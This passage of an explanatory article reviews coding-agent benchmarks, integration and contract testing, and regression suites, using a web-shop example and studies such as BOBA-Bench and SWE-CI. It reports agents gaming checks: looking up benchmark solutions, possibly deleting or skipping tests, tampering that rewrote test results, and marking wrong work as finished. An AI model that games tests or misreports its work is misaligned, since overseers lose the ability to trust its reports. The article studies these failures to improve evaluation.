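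Weak tests are a problem for real projects as well as benchmarks. The tests that missed the imaginary coordinates were SymPy's own, so a wrong patch that passes them in a benchmark can also pass them in the project, even though SymPy is mature and has experienced maintainers.

The study by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how much a project gains by running its whole test suite. About 96 of the 877 patches (11%) were wrong, and the full suites caught 68 of them, or roughly 70%. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the suites caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches. Both figures understate the suites' overall detection rate, because these patches had already passed some of the projects' tests. Even so, a suite that catches most simple planted faults may do much worse on an agent's subtler errors.

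### Which benchmarks developers use in late 2026

Since the SWE-bench Pro audit, developers have mostly turned to newer benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported results for its GPT-6 Astra model on DeepSWE, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a widely cited average that has changed even faster. The index began in May with a version of SWE-bench Pro as its code-writing component. DeepSWE replaced it in June, and FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in October. The version in use since November gives equal weight to three benchmarks:

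- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 tasks that involve changing real open-source projects.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, in areas such as software engineering, security and scientific computing.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about how existing code behaves.

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, consists of 113 long software engineering tasks. It is still in use, but the leading models now have very similar scores. InfoQ (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The software company Vellum compares this with 72.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The 1.4-point gap between the two OpenAI models amounts to fewer than two tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work, a score of 74% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points. The margin on the difference between two models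 is probably smaller, because they attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones, but a 1.4-point gap is still too small to show which model is better.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has an interest in the results, designed FrontierCode to fix the faults that the audits found. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. For each task, the maintainer checks the grading with a deliberately bad solution, which should fail, and a valid solution unlike the reference one, which should pass. If an agent picks a different function name, a language model can adapt the tests to match, which would have dealt with the `get_annotation` problem. The tasks are private to limit contamination. Cognition reports that FrontierCode's false positive rate (wrong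 solutions that pass) is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

The FrontierCode benchmark requires a solution to be good enough for a maintainer to merge (accept into the project). This standard responds to experiments by the evaluation group METR, which found that maintainers would often reject patches from models with high benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading as a combination of hidden tests and the maintainers' own criteria, including the project's conventions. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

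As a result, working code can score zero. In one task, the agent had to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer message and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was the same, but the maintainer had made consistent use of the function an essential criterion, because someone might later change where warnings go. That criterion is sensible, but it means a FrontierCode score of 30% does not imply that 70% of the code fails to work.

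Cheating remains a problem even in newer benchmarks. Artificial Analysis lets agents use the internet in FrontierCode but gives zero to any attempt that looked up the original solution. Terminal-Bench 4.1 exists partly because its predecessor's tests rejected some valid solutions and were easier to cheat.

### Choosing a model

The shop's owner has to pick an agent before it has written any code for the shop. Benchmark scores can help with that choice if the owner pays more attention to the models' ranking than to their percentages.

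Four models had published scores on both SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks in June 2026. The figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and from Lu and colleagues:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode, hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

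The percentages differ widely, but SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode rank these four in the same order, so either would have led to the same choice, despite the broken tasks. Rankings do not always stay the same when the benchmark changes. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, which had 73.

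The SWE-ABS results are consistent with this. The rankings of 30 agents under the original and stronger tests had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. Large gaps between agents mostly remained, but the order near the top changed. A team choosing between two agents a few points apart would do better to treat them as tied and try both on a few dozen of its own past requests, along the lines Anthropic recommends for regression evaluations.

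### Deciding how much to delegate

A single average is not much use for deciding which jobs to hand over, but results by difficulty or type of task can be. Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply that it scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, 55% on the middle 50 and 13% on the hardest 50.

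Newer models do better, but if they show a similar pattern, the shop could let the agent handle small fixes largely by itself and have a programmer plan the difficult changes or read them closely. The shop can only guess how difficult a new request will be, so this policy would only set the default amount of checking for each kind of work. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate scores for writing code, using a terminal and answering questions about code. An agent that does well only at answering questions might still be worth using to explain an unfamiliar codebase.

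### Tracking progress

Regression suites can't measure AI progress in general, because every project has different tests and a good project's tests nearly always pass, whoever wrote the code. Comparing models over time requires giving them all the same tasks, as a benchmark does. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, charts scores from GPT-4o onward. The center's researchers first reproduced OpenAI's reported result for GPT-5.4 to check that their setup did not distort the scores.

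Coding agents have improved, even allowing for flawed tests. The best score on the original SWE-bench was 1.96% in 2023, whereas the leading agents still scored above 60% on SWE-bench Verified with the stronger SWE-ABS tests. Contamination could account for part of that rise, but models have also improved on private tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest FrontierCode tasks, more than double the previous best score, set only days or weeks earlier.

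Small changes in scores over time are much less informative, especially when the benchmark has also changed. Between May and November, Artificial Analysis replaced the code-writing and terminal tasks in its index and changed how it grades the questions about existing code, so an agent's May score is not directly comparable with its successor's November score.

### Safety decisions

AI companies also use capability evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release and what restrictions it needs. One reason OpenAI gives for auditing the benchmarks is that it tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dealing with severe risks from its models. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier that year because of its abilities in cybersecurity. A developer has to make such a decision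 before customers have used the model to write anything, and testing the developer's own product would not show what the model could do to other people's software, which is the concern.

A company choosing a coding agent should worry most about wrong fixes that pass the tests, because they make the agent look better than it is. For a safety decision, over-strict tests can be more dangerous, because they can make a model look less capable than it is. If a third of the tasks in a cybersecurity evaluation were impossible to pass, a model with the skill to do every task would score about 67%, and a developer whose threshold for extra safeguards was 70% would not apply them.

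## What do integration tests catch that tests of single functions miss?

Once the shop's owner has chosen an agent, the agent's code still has to pass the shop's own tests. A unit test checks one part at a time, so it can miss faults in how the parts interact. Two functions can each work correctly alone but fail together because one sends something the other doesn't expect.

### Two correct functions and a wrong charge

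Suppose the web shop now sells in Europe, so the discount function takes and returns euros. The payment company's service expects a whole number of cents. An agent writes the checkout code that connects them, along with two unit tests:

```
def checkout(total, payments):
    amount = discount(total)
    return payments.charge(amount)

def test_discount():
    assert discount(200) == 180

def test_checkout():
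    payments = Mock()                     # accepts any call
    payments.charge.return_value = True
    assert checkout(200, payments)
    payments.charge.assert_called_with(180)
```

Both tests pass. The payment company has unit tests too. With a mock in place of the bank, they confirm that a request to charge 18000 takes €180 from the customer, and they also pass. Then someone writes the first integration test. It uses the payment company's test mode, which behaves like the real service but moves no money:

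```
def test_checkout_with_payment_service():
    payments = connect(mode="test")
    checkout(200, payments)
    assert payments.last_receipt() == "€180.00"
```

This test fails, because the receipt is for €1.80. Without it, the shop would have started selling its goods for a hundredth of their price. The mock hid the fault as follows:

1. `discount(200)` returned 180, which is correct in euros.
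2. `checkout` passed 180 to the mock. The real service would have treated this as 180 cents, but the mock just recorded the number and returned `True`, as it would have done for 18000 or −5.
3. The last line of the unit test compared the recorded number with 180. The agent chose that expected value because it had assumed that `charge` takes euros, so the comparison confirmed the mistake.

The checkout code should call `payments.charge(round(amount * 100))`, but that change makes the unit test `test_checkout` fail. A coverage report wouldn't reveal the bug either, because the unit tests run every line of `checkout`.

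An integration test needs to check the right result as well as connect the real service. If the test above had only checked that `checkout` returned `True`, it would have triggered the fault and still passed, because €1.80 is a valid charge. It catches the fault because it checks the payment company's receipt, which shows what the customer paid, whatever the agent assumed about `charge`.

Mocks can also hide other mismatches. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that writes XML files and needs each object's name before it starts writing that object. A mock accepts the naming and writing calls in either order, but the real component raises an error if the name is missing. The required order is part of the interface, but it doesn't appear in either function's signature.

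Still, a mock can test some situations that are hard to arrange with a real service. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment function that should try again if the bank's server times out. The mock times out on the first call and succeeds on the second. A faulty version of the function asks for authorization a third time, even though the second call succeeded. It returns the right answer, so only a count of the calls to the mock exposes the fault.

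### Why agents may be prone to this

An agent that writes checkout code can usually read the signature `charge(amount)` and perhaps some documentation. It often has no account with the payment company, or no network access, so it can't try a charge and look at the receipt. If it guesses that the amount is in euros, it writes that guess into both the checkout code and the mock. People make this mistake too, but if a second programmer writes the mock, they might guess differently, and the test would then fail.

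Hora and Robbes (2026) measured parts of this explanation in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, which examined 1.2 million commits (saved changes) that programmers and agents made in 2025. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the other commits. Agents might work on projects that need more mocks, so Hora and Robbes also compared commits within projects. In the 179 projects with the most agent activity, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for the others, which they class as a small effect. In projects with less agent activity, the difference was negligible. They identified agents by the names attached to commits, so some of the commits counted as human probably contain AI-written code too.

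Ning and colleagues measured how closely the mocks resemble good ones. They gave three agents, all running the same DeepSeek model, 165 tasks from real Java and Python projects. The agents could run the tests but had no access to the network or to the code of the component they were replacing. When an agent finished within the time limit, its tests passed more than 99% of the time. But the mocks' canned responses often differed from those in the reference tests. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the agents averaged 69% in Java and 49% in Python. These figures don't translate directly into error rates, because a response can differ from the reference and still be correct.

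In Python, the DeepSeek model alone, unable to run anything, scored about 64% on reproducing the responses, well above the agents' 49%. Running the tests evidently did not help the agents make their mocks realistic, which makes sense because a test can pass as easily with an unrealistic mock as with a realistic one.

Neither study counted how often an agent builds the same wrong assumption into both its code and its mock, or how many faults reach users as a result, so that part of the explanation is practitioners' judgement. Hora and Robbes suggest that mocked tests may be easier to generate and less effective at checking real interactions, but did not test either point.

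In one case, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 build a program for making retro video games. The result looked finished, and the characters appeared on the screen, but they did not respond to the controls because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. Nothing on the screen showed this broken connection. Anthropic then added a planning agent and a second agent that clicked through the running program and checked its interface and database. This time the game worked, but the run cost more than 20 times as much.

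However, agents can often get an interface right when the requirements describe it well. *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (Adnan, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports on 144 microservices, small programs that work together over a network, written by three agents. Services that the agents built from written requirements alone passed 81% to 98% of their integration tests. When the agents added a service to an existing system, it passed only 50% to 76% of its unit tests. These results don't show that agents are better at connections than at individual functions, because the two kinds of test were used on different tasks. Some of the unit tests also refer to internal classes by name, so they would reject a working service with a different internal structure.

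### The Django patch that fixed one function of two

The SWE-bench Verified task django-11276 contains a real fault of this kind. Django's `escape()` function replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links. Its input may already have been through `escape()`, so it first has to turn the codes back into characters. The task was to change the format of the codes so that an apostrophe becomes `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`.

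The human fix updated both `escape()` and `urlize()`, but the coding agent Trae updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` was still written for the old format. Trae's patch still passed because the developers' test checks only the output of `escape()`. A similar test in the shop example would check the discount of 180 but not the receipt.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, searched the whole benchmark for gaps like this one. As in the SWE-ABS study, they planted plausible mistakes in each human fix and had a language model write tests to catch the wrong versions that passed the benchmark's tests. At least one wrong version passed for 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). To avoid over-strict tests, they rewrote the human fix without changing its behavior, for instance by renaming variables, and discarded any test that the rewritten fix failed. Trae's patch fails the new test for the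 Django task, which sends text through both functions and checks the final link.

This produced 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks. They lowered the scores of the ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points and rejected 329 patches that had previously passed. Li and colleagues examined 66 of these patches by hand to see what had exposed them:

| What the new tests added | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
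| Better inputs | 36 | 54.5% |
| End-to-end checks across dependent code | 27 | 40.9% |
| Checks after the program's state had changed | 3 | 4.6% |

The 41% is the best available estimate of how much the missing connections matter, but it comes from a small sample, and the true share could be between about 29% and 53%. It also applies only to faults that the benchmark's tests had missed. The wrong versions differed from the human fix only in or near the lines that the fix changed. If an agent's patch broke a distant function that the human fix never touched, the new tests would probably miss it, so the real share may be higher.

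More than half of the patches failed once the tests used better inputs. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the original test used numbers for which rounding and cutting off the decimals give the same result. A unit test with a different number would have caught that fault. A team that responded to the Django case by writing only integration tests would neglect this larger group of failures.

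In the Django task about launching a database program, one test replaces the launch with a mock that always succeeds. A wrong version of the fix that no longer checks for errors passes this test because the mock never produces an error.

### If a team can afford only one type

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, November 2026) advises teams that have to focus on one type of test to pick end-to-end tests. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the Claude Code team's own code, so the team relies heavily on automatic checks. Osmani argues that end-to-end tests are hard to game because the whole feature either works or doesn't. They also give the agent a clear definition of "done". A failed end-to-end test can supply a trace of each step and a screenshot. In Osmani's example, the trace shows that the "Place order" button stayed disabled because the payment form never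 loaded, whereas a failed unit test reports only a timeout after 30 seconds.

This advice comes from experience, and Osmani gives no measurements that compare the types of test. Whether end-to-end tests are hard to pass with broken code also depends on what they check. Osmani describes a test that adds an item to a cart, checks out and reaches a confirmation page. If the test checked only that the page appeared, it would pass in the euros-and-cents example, where the customer reaches the page after paying the wrong amount, €1.80.

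*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a weak check of this kind in an application for which an agent wrote all the tests. One file had no unit tests of its own, but it had 100% statement coverage because a large acceptance test (a test of whole features from the user's side) happened to run its code. When mutation testing planted faults in the file, the tests missed 13 of them.

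One advantage of unit tests is speed, which makes it practical to try many cases. If a shop has 5 discount rules, 4 countries' tax rules and 3 payment methods, there are 60 combinations to test from end to end but only 12 rules and methods to test separately. The separate tests can't show that the parts fit together, but a few integration tests can.

Unit tests also locate a fault more precisely. Osmani's trace helps the agent by showing which step of the purchase failed and what the customer would see, but the faulty line could be in any of several components. The timeout in Osmani's example is also unusually uninformative for a unit test failure. Most failing unit tests report the expected and actual values.

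The third advantage, which Osmani concedes, is that unit tests are less flaky. Suppose a suite has 100 end-to-end tests, each with a 1% chance of failing when the code is correct. If these failures are independent, 63% of runs will include at least one. Osmani warns that an agent learns from flaky tests to rerun them instead of fixing the code. When tests are slow, the agent makes more changes between runs, so it is harder to tell which one caused a failure. Both problems affect end-to-end tests more than any other kind.

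### Real parts inside the project, contracts at its edge

Two useful kinds of test fall between a fully mocked unit test and a browser session. One kind uses the real components within a single project. Xu and colleagues call these low-level integration tests and consider them fast enough to run on every change. In the shop, such a test would run `checkout` with the real discount function and a real database.

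These tests are harder for language models to write because they have to set up the real components correctly. In one example, a model tried to create an object by calling a function that didn't exist. Xu and colleagues' tool, IntTestGen, reduces such errors by giving the model examples of how the project already uses each component. On an established set of Java projects, its tests scored 52% on mutation testing, which measures how well tests detect deliberately planted faults. An earlier tool that relies on mocks scored 38%. On newer and more complex projects, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points, although IntTestGen's tests still ran much more of the code. These scores are limited evidence of how well the tests catch mismatches between components, since most planted faults are small mistakes within one component.

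Contract tests suit a service that another team or company runs. A contract test checks the agreed interface between two services without needing both to run together. The shop's contract with the payment company might contain this example:

```
request:   {"amount": 18000, "currency": "EUR"}
response:  {"status": "paid", "receipt": "€180.00"}
```

In the first half of the test, the shop runs `checkout(200)` against a stand-in that accepts only the request in the contract. The agent's code sends 180, so the test fails within milliseconds, without contacting the real service. The second half sends the contract's request to the real service and checks that the response matches the contract. Normally the team that runs the service does this whenever it changes its code. A small shop can't make a payment company run the shop's tests, but it can run the second half itself in the service's test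 mode, perhaps once a night.

Both halves are necessary. If an agent wrote the contract and assumed an amount of 180 meant €180, the first half would pass, but the second would fail when the real service returned a receipt for €1.80. The second half also fails if the payment company changes its interface, a change that an ordinary mock would not reveal.

Many companies already publish a machine-readable description of their interface in a format called OpenAPI. The description lists the requests that the service accepts and the type of each value. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) used such descriptions to block any output that broke the rules while a model was writing a request. This eliminated illegal addresses and arguments, and on average the models produced more correct requests. When parts of the description were also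 added to the prompt, there were still no illegal requests, but several models produced fewer correct ones than they had with neither method. A legal request can still be wrong. A contract that specifies only types would accept both 180 and 18000, because both are whole numbers, so it also needs an example that connects the number to an amount of money.

### Dividing the effort

Whether a test catches the euros-and-cents fault depends on what it connects to and on what it checks:

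| Test | What it checks | Catches the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| `discount` alone | the result is 180 | no |
| `checkout` with the agent's mock | the mock received 180 | no |
| `checkout` with a stand-in from the contract | the request was for 18000 | yes |
| `checkout` with the service in test mode | the charge succeeded | no |
| `checkout` with the service in test mode | the receipt is for €180.00 | yes |
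| a purchase in a browser | the confirmation page appears | no |
| a purchase in a browser | the receipt is for €180.00 | yes |

Bender's guideline, under which most tests are unit tests, predates coding agents, and none of these studies measured the best mix for code that agents write. If agents do tend to make mistakes at interfaces, it would be reasonable to move some effort from mocked unit tests to the middle. For the shop, that might mean:

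- unit tests for rules with many cases, such as discounts, taxes and rounding
- integration tests with real components for everything inside the project, including the database
- contract tests for the payment service and any other outside company
- a handful of end-to-end tests for the most important tasks, such as buying something and getting a refund, each of which checks the amount of money that moved

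The agent could run the unit tests after every edit and the heavier tests before it commits its work, which is when Osmani recommends running them.

The team can also tell the agent when to use mocks. The open-source project browser-use tells agents never to mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, although two seemed to break the rule. Most teams give no such instruction. Of about 112,000 Claude Code instruction files on GitHub, 102,000 mention tests but only 13,000 mention mocks.

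If the shop could use only one type of test, Osmani's choice would be sensible, as long as the tests check the receipts. The shop has a few simple rules and many connections, and a broken checkout stops all sales. Unit tests would be better for a tax calculation library with no user interface, because nearly everything that can go wrong is inside a single function.

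## How do regression suites catch what coding agents break?

The receipt test remains useful after the agent finishes the checkout code, because a later change can break the behavior it checks. Suppose the owner asks for gift cards. The shop stores gift card balances in cents, so the agent changes `discount` to return cents too. Gift cards work, but `checkout` still multiplies the discounted total by 100, and a customer with a €200 basket pays €18,000. A test of gift cards alone would miss this error, but the regression suite also reruns the receipt test, which catches it.

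### Comparing the results before and after a change

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the suite on the code as it stands before the change, and save each test's result under its name.
2. Apply the agent's change to a clean copy of the code.
3. Rerun the same tests, either all of them or those that the change could affect.
4. Compare the two results for each test.
5. Trace every new failure to the change that caused it, then fix the code, or the test if it is out of date.

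For the gift card request, the comparison might look like this:

| Test | Before | After | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a gift card pays for a basket | fails | passes | the new feature works |
| a refund cancels the order | passes | passes | no sign of damage |
| the receipt for a €200 basket is €180.00 | passes | fails | a regression |
| a French invoice shows the tax | fails | fails | an old problem |

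Running the same tests before and after a change shows whether the change caused a failure, but someone still has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta describe a case from one of their 20-request chains, in which Claude Fable 5 was adding a function to lkml, a small Python library, and saw two tests fail. It found that both tests also failed on the code it had started from, and correctly concluded that its own change had not caused the failures. It then added a colon to some output to make the tests pass. But the tests were out of date, because an earlier request had specified that output without a colon, and the fix broke two newer tests that the agent couldn't see.

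By the end of these chains, about a quarter of the tests for earlier requests were out of date because the projects' developers had deliberately changed the behavior those tests checked. If the shop's owner raises the discount to 15%, for example, the test that expects €180.00 should fail.

Tracing a failure is easy if the suite runs after every change, because there is only one new change to check. If 20 changes have piled up, a binary search can find the one that caused the failure. The programmer runs the failing test on the version after the tenth change, then on the version halfway through whichever half contains the switch from pass to fail, and so on. This takes at most five runs, and Git, the program that most projects use to record changes, can automate it with the command `git bisect`. A flaky test, which can pass or fail on the same code, can lead the search to the wrong change.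 Cuadron and Gupta ran their candidate tests three times before and three times after the developers' own change to exclude flaky ones.

An agent can also delete, rename or skip a test, and a report that lists only failures would not show this. In BOBA-Bench, the benchmark that Cuadron and Gupta built from their chains, the grading program runs in a separate container from the agent. It restores the original test files before each run and counts anything other than a pass as a failure. Cuadron and Gupta also discarded 32 candidate chains after an audit found tampering in test environments that a model had repaired, including code that rewrote passing results as failures.

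### Choosing which tests to rerun

Rerunning everything is the simplest policy, and for a small project it costs almost nothing. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that one check with their hidden tests took about 17 seconds and a tenth of a cent of computing. Twenty checks would cost two cents, while the agents' work on a chain cost $9 to $22 on average. (This leaves out the cost of writing the tests.)

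In large projects, a test selection tool tries to run only the tests relevant to a change. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites findings that building and testing take 91% of machine time on GitHub's automation service, and that only about 8% to 17% of tests are relevant to a typical change.

Most such tools keep a map of the code that each test depends on. When the agent changes `discount`, the tool follows the map back to `checkout`, then to the receipt test, and selects that test. It skips the newsletter tests. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) divides the work into three phases, in which the tool selects tests using the previous version's map, runs them, and updates the map. The tool can build the map by reading the code, which can be faster, or by recording which code each test runs, which is usually more precise and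 less likely to leave out a test that matters.

A missing link in the map can hide a regression. Suppose the shop reads its tax rates from a settings file. A map that covers only Python code doesn't link that file to any test, so an agent could change the French tax rate without triggering any tests.

Dependencies in Python code are hard to map. To find out which function `payments.charge` refers to, a tool has to work out what kind of object `payments` is, which may depend on what happens when the program runs. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which a leading tool for mapping calls failed on 11 of 50 projects and, on the rest, found only 49% of the calls that occurred. Mapping dependencies between whole files avoids this problem, but importing one file often makes Python run many others, so nearly every test seems to depend on nearly every file.

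Their own tool, NameRTS, first assumes that the name `charge` could refer to anything in the project with that name, then rules out some candidates using the surrounding code and records of earlier test runs. On 500 commits from ten projects, it skipped 70% of test files and cut testing time by 46%. In 99.6% of commits, it selected every test file that ran the changed code. BabelRTS, the best existing tool they compared it with, works with whole files. It skipped only about 28% of test files and selected every affected one in only 76.6% of commits. A skipped test would not necessarily have failed, so BabelRTS would have missed a regression in fewer than the remaining 23.4% of commits.

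Some studies have checked whether test selection keeps the tests that fail. *Feature-oriented Test Case Selection and Prioritization During the Evolution of Highly-Configurable Systems* (2024) tried several methods on Libssh, a networking library. Selecting tests by changed file alone saved a lot of time but did poorly at picking the tests that revealed failures. A method that tracked the program's features always picked those tests, but for one commit it had to run 162 of the 316 tests. Facebook has used machine learning to select tests. According to *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), its system had at least a 99% chance of selecting a test that would have caught a regression, so up to one regression in 100 could get past the first check.

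A team can limit the damage from regressions by letting the agent run selected tests as it works and rerunning the whole suite later. A long delay is risky because the agent may already be building on code it has broken.

### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench, from November 2026, measures what happens when nobody checks a coding agent's work. Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains of 20 requests each from parts of the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to one or more consecutive commits in which the developers changed both the code and its tests. A language model wrote the instructions from the new tests without access to the developers' code, and models from three companies all had to rate the instructions sufficient. The median request requires the agent to pass two new tests and keep 45 existing ones passing.

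The agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and works on the code left from the previous request. It can run the code and any tests it can see or write. When it submits its work, the grading program runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass. Wrong work is a silent miss, because the agent reports it as finished and nothing flags the error. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times, all with the same simple harness.

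Besides the 95% for single requests and the 51% for whole chains mentioned earlier, the results include a third success rate. Inside chains, the agents completed 66% to 84% of requests, depending on the model. The three figures differ mostly in how they count an old mistake:

- The 95% is for single requests that start from correct code, so no earlier mistake can affect them.
- Inside a chain, a request counts as complete only if the tests still failing from earlier requests pass too. One unrepaired mistake therefore counts against every request that follows.
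- A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every test, even if something was broken along the way.

Take an agent that makes a single mistake in 20 requests, at request 8. Its rate of new mistakes is 5% whatever happens next, but the other two figures depend on when it repairs the damage:

| Mistake at request 8 | Requests completed | Chain completed? |
|---|---|---|
| repaired at request 9 | 19 of 20 (95%) | yes |
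| repaired at request 13 | 15 of 20 (75%) | yes |
| never repaired | 7 of 20 (35%) | no |

Across all ten models' first attempts, 73% of requests ended with every test passing. Another 18% added no new failure but left an old one in place, and about 9% introduced a new failure. That 9% is higher than the 5% for single requests, partly because some requests started from broken code. The single requests may also have been easier, since they came from points in the chains that the agents had reached with their own correct code.

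Agents rarely repaired old mistakes. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in these runs, 27% passed again later, usually within one or two requests. If failures were independent, 36% of chains would be expected to end well, and these repairs help explain why more did. If only chains in which nothing ever went wrong count as successes, the average falls to just under 40%, close to that prediction.

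### What the agents broke

In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request. Such regressions made up 44% of the first failures in a chain. In 85% of these first regressions, the broken test covered the agent's own work on an earlier request in the same chain, typically about three requests back.

One case comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels a programmer puts above a function to give it extra behavior. Each had to work by itself, and GPT-5.6 did this correctly. Request 9 asked for the three to work when stacked on the same function. In its new conversation, the agent searched the project's history for behavior to preserve, saw that the decorators had only just been added, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract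 to preserve." It redesigned them, and two of the three stopped working by themselves. The new test for request 9 and the tests the agent could see passed. Only the two hidden tests from request 8 failed. Four of the other nine models failed the same two tests on their first attempt.

That change would have passed a check of the new feature alone. Cuadron and Gupta found the same pattern in 38.5% of first failures, where every new test passed and only tests of earlier behavior failed. This share is probably the most direct measure of what a regression suite adds to tests of the latest request. The true share could be higher, because the hidden tests miss damage to behavior they don't check.

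Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, found frequent regressions over longer stretches of development. Each of their 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and aims for a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits newer. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The main score builds on the net gain in passing tests:

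$$a = \frac{n - n_0}{n_* - n_0}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests that pass now, $n_0$ the number that passed at the start, and $n_*$ the number that pass in the developers' newer version. If $n$ falls below $n_0$, the denominator is $n_0$. Suppose 50 tests pass at the start and 60 should pass at the end. An agent that fixes seven tests and breaks three scores 0.4, the same as one that fixes four and breaks none. A total can hide regressions this way, so finding them requires comparing results test by test.

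Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks in which no passing test ever broke. It was below 25% for most of the 20 models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%. But the instructions forbade both agents to run tests, so they couldn't notice a regression before an outside system ran the suite. In BOBA-Bench, where agents could run tests, 57% to 77% of attempts had no regression. The two benchmarks' models and tasks differ too much for that gap to show how much running the tests helped.

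### Agent-written code and unchecked code

Chains might fail because agents write messy code that is hard to build on, or because they build on mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta distinguished between these explanations by giving agents the same request with different starting code.

One experiment isolated the effect of authorship by comparing how well agents built on code from the project's developers and on their own code, after both had passed every hidden test so far. Agents' success rate was 1 percentage point lower on their own code, on average across 11 models, and the largest gap was 3.6 points. Agent code that has passed the tests is therefore nearly as good a base as human code, at least for the next request.

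Unchecked mistakes did much more harm. After a silent miss, the next request failed its own tests 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a verified success. The average increase was 18 points. Some of this is because difficult requests tend to follow other difficult requests. To allow for that, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code:

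| Model | Next request fails, on its own broken code | Same requests fail, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 6% |

The broken code itself therefore adds roughly 9 to 19 points, although the estimate for Claude Fable 5 is uncertain enough that the effect could be zero. Failures also became more common as mistakes accumulated. Claude Opus 5 passed 96% of requests that built on no earlier failures and 61% of those that built on three or more. The requests in the second group came from chains that were already going badly, so the accumulated mistakes don't account for the whole drop.

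This is a reason for the shop to run the suite after every request. If the gift card change breaks the receipt and nobody notices for a week, the agent may write code for refunds, invoices and sales reports that expects `discount` to return cents. Correcting the original mistake would then break that code.

### What an agent can do with a failed test

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether coding agents could repair their work when told only that verification had failed. After each failed request except the last, the agent got this message and one chance to fix its work in a fresh conversation. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it was small enough to be due to chance.

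The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because the agent had to rediscover how the code worked before it could fix it. The suite, including all the old tests, therefore needs to run again after each repair.

Naming the failing tests worked better than the bare message. In the two models with complete results for this comparison, one repair round fixed this share of the misses:

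| Model | Bare message | Failing tests named | Bare message, up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 45% | 29% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13% | 37% | 14% |

Even so, more than half of the misses remained after a round with named tests. Those rounds also broke a passing test more often, about 12% of the time, compared with 7% and 5% for the bare message. An ordinary regression suite gives an agent more information than a test name, since the agent can usually read the test and see the expected and actual values. For the shop, "expected €180.00, got €18,000.00" nearly identifies the bug.

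Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much it helps agents to have a test suite they can read. They ran the comparison of human and agent code twice, once with the tests for earlier requests included in the project and once without them. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models whose runs had no technical problems, including the tests raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points. The agents already succeeded about 94% of the time without the tests, so this was a large part of the possible improvement. Some of the gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the benefit of catching regressions.

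### Telling the agent which tests are at risk

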